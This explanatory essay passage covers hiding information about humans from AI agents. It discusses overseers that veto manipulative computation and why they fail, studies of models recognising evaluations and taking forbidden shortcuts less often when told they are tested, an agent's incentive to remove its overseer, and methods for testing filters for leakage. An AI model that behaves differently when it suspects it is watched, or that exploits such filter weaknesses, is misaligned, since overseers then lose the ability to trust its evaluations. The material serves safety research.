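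The argument for safety is a proof by contradiction. To find a plan that manipulates the person, the agent would have to predict the person's responses well. If it could do that using K, so could the overseer, which predicts at least as well. But the overseer has vetoed every result that would have made its own predictions accurate. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how a computation is written. Banning particular programs would fail, since a different program can compute the same result.

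TsviBT concludes that this doesn't work, partly because data and thinking can substitute for each other. A sufficiently powerful agent could work out a great deal about a programmer from a short conversation. A simple learning algorithm with plenty of records of human behaviour could find manipulative tactics without running anything that looks like a detailed model of a person. Limiting only computations or only observations therefore leaves the other route open.

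The agent can also learn from the overseer's decisions. When the overseer vetoes X, nothing enters K, but the agent learns that X would have revealed something about the person. The safety argument compares the agent with an overseer that knows only K, so it doesn't cover an agent that has both K and a record of vetoes.

The overseer can detect information about the person only if it is uncertain about them itself. If it could already predict the person perfectly, no result would improve its predictions, so it would approve everything. A milder form of this problem appears as K grows. The overseer needs more time to read a longer list, and with that time it may be able to infer things about the person from results that seemed harmless when it approved them.

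Choosing the right quantity to limit is also hard. Suppose the person approves half of all plans and rejects the rest with one of 1,024 equally likely explanations. The agent's uncertainty about the response is 6 bits. If a computation reveals that a particular plan will be rejected, the uncertainty rises to 10 bits, because all 1,024 explanations are still equally likely. An overseer that checked only whether total uncertainty stayed high would allow this computation, even though it tells the agent that the plan will be rejected.

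Even with a perfect measure, useful work for people reveals something about them, because a good plan is one the person will approve, and finding it reveals something about what they approve of. A strict overseer would therefore have to veto the search for a cancer cure along with the search for a convincing fake. It might also veto general tools, such as a faster way to invert matrices, because they help with modelling people as well as with medicine.

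Finally, an agent can do great harm with very little modelling. To control what happens in a region, it could destroy everything there and rebuild, just as a robot can shut every door in a building without knowing which ones were open. The scheme also gives the agent a strong reason to get rid of the overseer. All of this is theoretical, and nobody has built such an overseer. But several of the objections, especially the one about useful work, also apply to simpler filters.

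### Recognising a test

Developers who test a model usually don't tell it that it is being tested, because a model that knows may behave differently. But tests differ from ordinary use in many small ways, and a model can combine these differences to work out that it is being tested, as the robot did with its hints.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored each transcript by the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 50% for a model that guesses. Accuracy ranged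 from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

The models also relied on who wrote a conversation, which was a misleading proxy for whether it was real. Real conversations written by Claude Opus received an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for those written by GPT models and 0.60 for those written by Gemini. Even after the researchers replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation with newly generated ones, the identity of the original writer still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in scores.

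These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test without being asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, assuming that the models answer honestly and that the question doesn't distort the results.

Anthropic has also checked whether its models recognize tests without being prompted. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a choice it made. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's choices changed,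 or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark reduced the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative because they come from a few days' work. The models were also told about the benchmark, and they may behave differently when they work out for themselves that they are being tested.

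Other evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. In another study it cites, similar edits changed open-weight models' answers little or not at all. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model that scores well on Li and colleagues' benchmark may therefore behave the same way whether or not it is being tested.

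The uncertainty already affects safety assessments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

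### Testing whether a filter worked

A designer can check a filter by training a second model, the tester, to recover the hidden fact from whatever the agent receives. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tests text anonymisers in a similar way, but without training a new model. It asks a strong language model to infer the writer's personal attributes from a text's meaning, context and style, explain its evidence and rate its certainty, both before and after anonymisation. Whatever the model can still infer afterwards is leakage. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines an attribute inference attack as a search for the model and prompt that infer the most attributes correctly. By that standard, a filter should be judged by how well it withstands the best available attacker.

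A tester's accuracy means little without a baseline. If an aisle is clear 90% of the time, a tester that always answers "clear" will be right 90% of the time without any other information. For a yes-or-no fact with equally likely answers, the calculation used for the warehouse sensor converts the tester's accuracy into the minimum information in its inputs. An accuracy of 75% means that at least 0.19 bits leaked. A short test can't reliably distinguish a weak hint from luck, since someone who guesses will get at least 60 out of 100 answers right about 3% of the time.

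If the tester fails to find the fact, a more capable tester, or one with more examples, might still succeed. The tester should also receive everything that the agent will have, including its memory. A tester given one of the robot's hints at a time would be right 60% of the time, which would make the filter seem nearly sound, but a tester given all 101 would be right 98% of the time.

The tester can also examine what the agent represents internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. By the same measure that Li and colleagues used, the probes scored above 70% for all six models at the best layer. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but it doesn't show that they act on it.

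A tester that already knows the fact will report a leak even if there isn't one. A commenter under Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* pointed out that this is hard to avoid when the hidden subject is how people think. The designer could give the tester less time or computing power to learn, but the agent's model might then conceal its knowledge from the weaker tester. The overseer in the toy model would instead miss real leaks if it already knew everything about the person, because it would never find a computation informative.

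Invented facts avoid part of this difficulty. Treutlein and colleagues chose the label "City 50337" for Paris at random, so no tester could have known beforehand which city it meant. A designer could invent a fact, scatter its consequences through training text, apply the filter, and test whether a model trained on what remains can state the fact. The result would apply to a real fact only if that fact left similar traces.

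### Secrets that are likely to stay hidden

A random secret is the easiest to protect. Nothing else depends on it, so it has no proxies and an agent can't work it out by reasoning. The agent can only find a copy or guess. Three different guesses at a random four-digit code have a 0.03% chance of success, but 1,000 have a 10% chance, so the designer has to limit the number of attempts or use a longer code.

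Limiting how long the robot can collect hints also helps keep a fact hidden. If the robot receives one of its independent hints each day, it will be right 60% of the time after one day, 75% after 11 days and 98% after 101. If the hidden fact changes at random every 11 days, the old hints become useless and the robot never does better than 75%. Clearing its memory every 11 days sets the same limit when the fact doesn't change, as long as the hints leave no traces that it can find again.

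A narrow task makes the filter easier to check. A robot that follows a fixed route may need only a few inputs, and a designer can test all of them together. An assistant that reads its user's email and searches the web receives so many inputs that nobody could list the proxies among them. Facts about how people think are particularly hard to withhold from such an assistant, because they change little and the assistant needs many of them to be useful.

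Developers could choose more randomly when to test a model. If they tossed a coin for each real request to decide whether to use it as a test, nothing in the request would depend on the result. The model would have no clue until the test environment responded differently from the real one, for example when an order it had placed never arrived.
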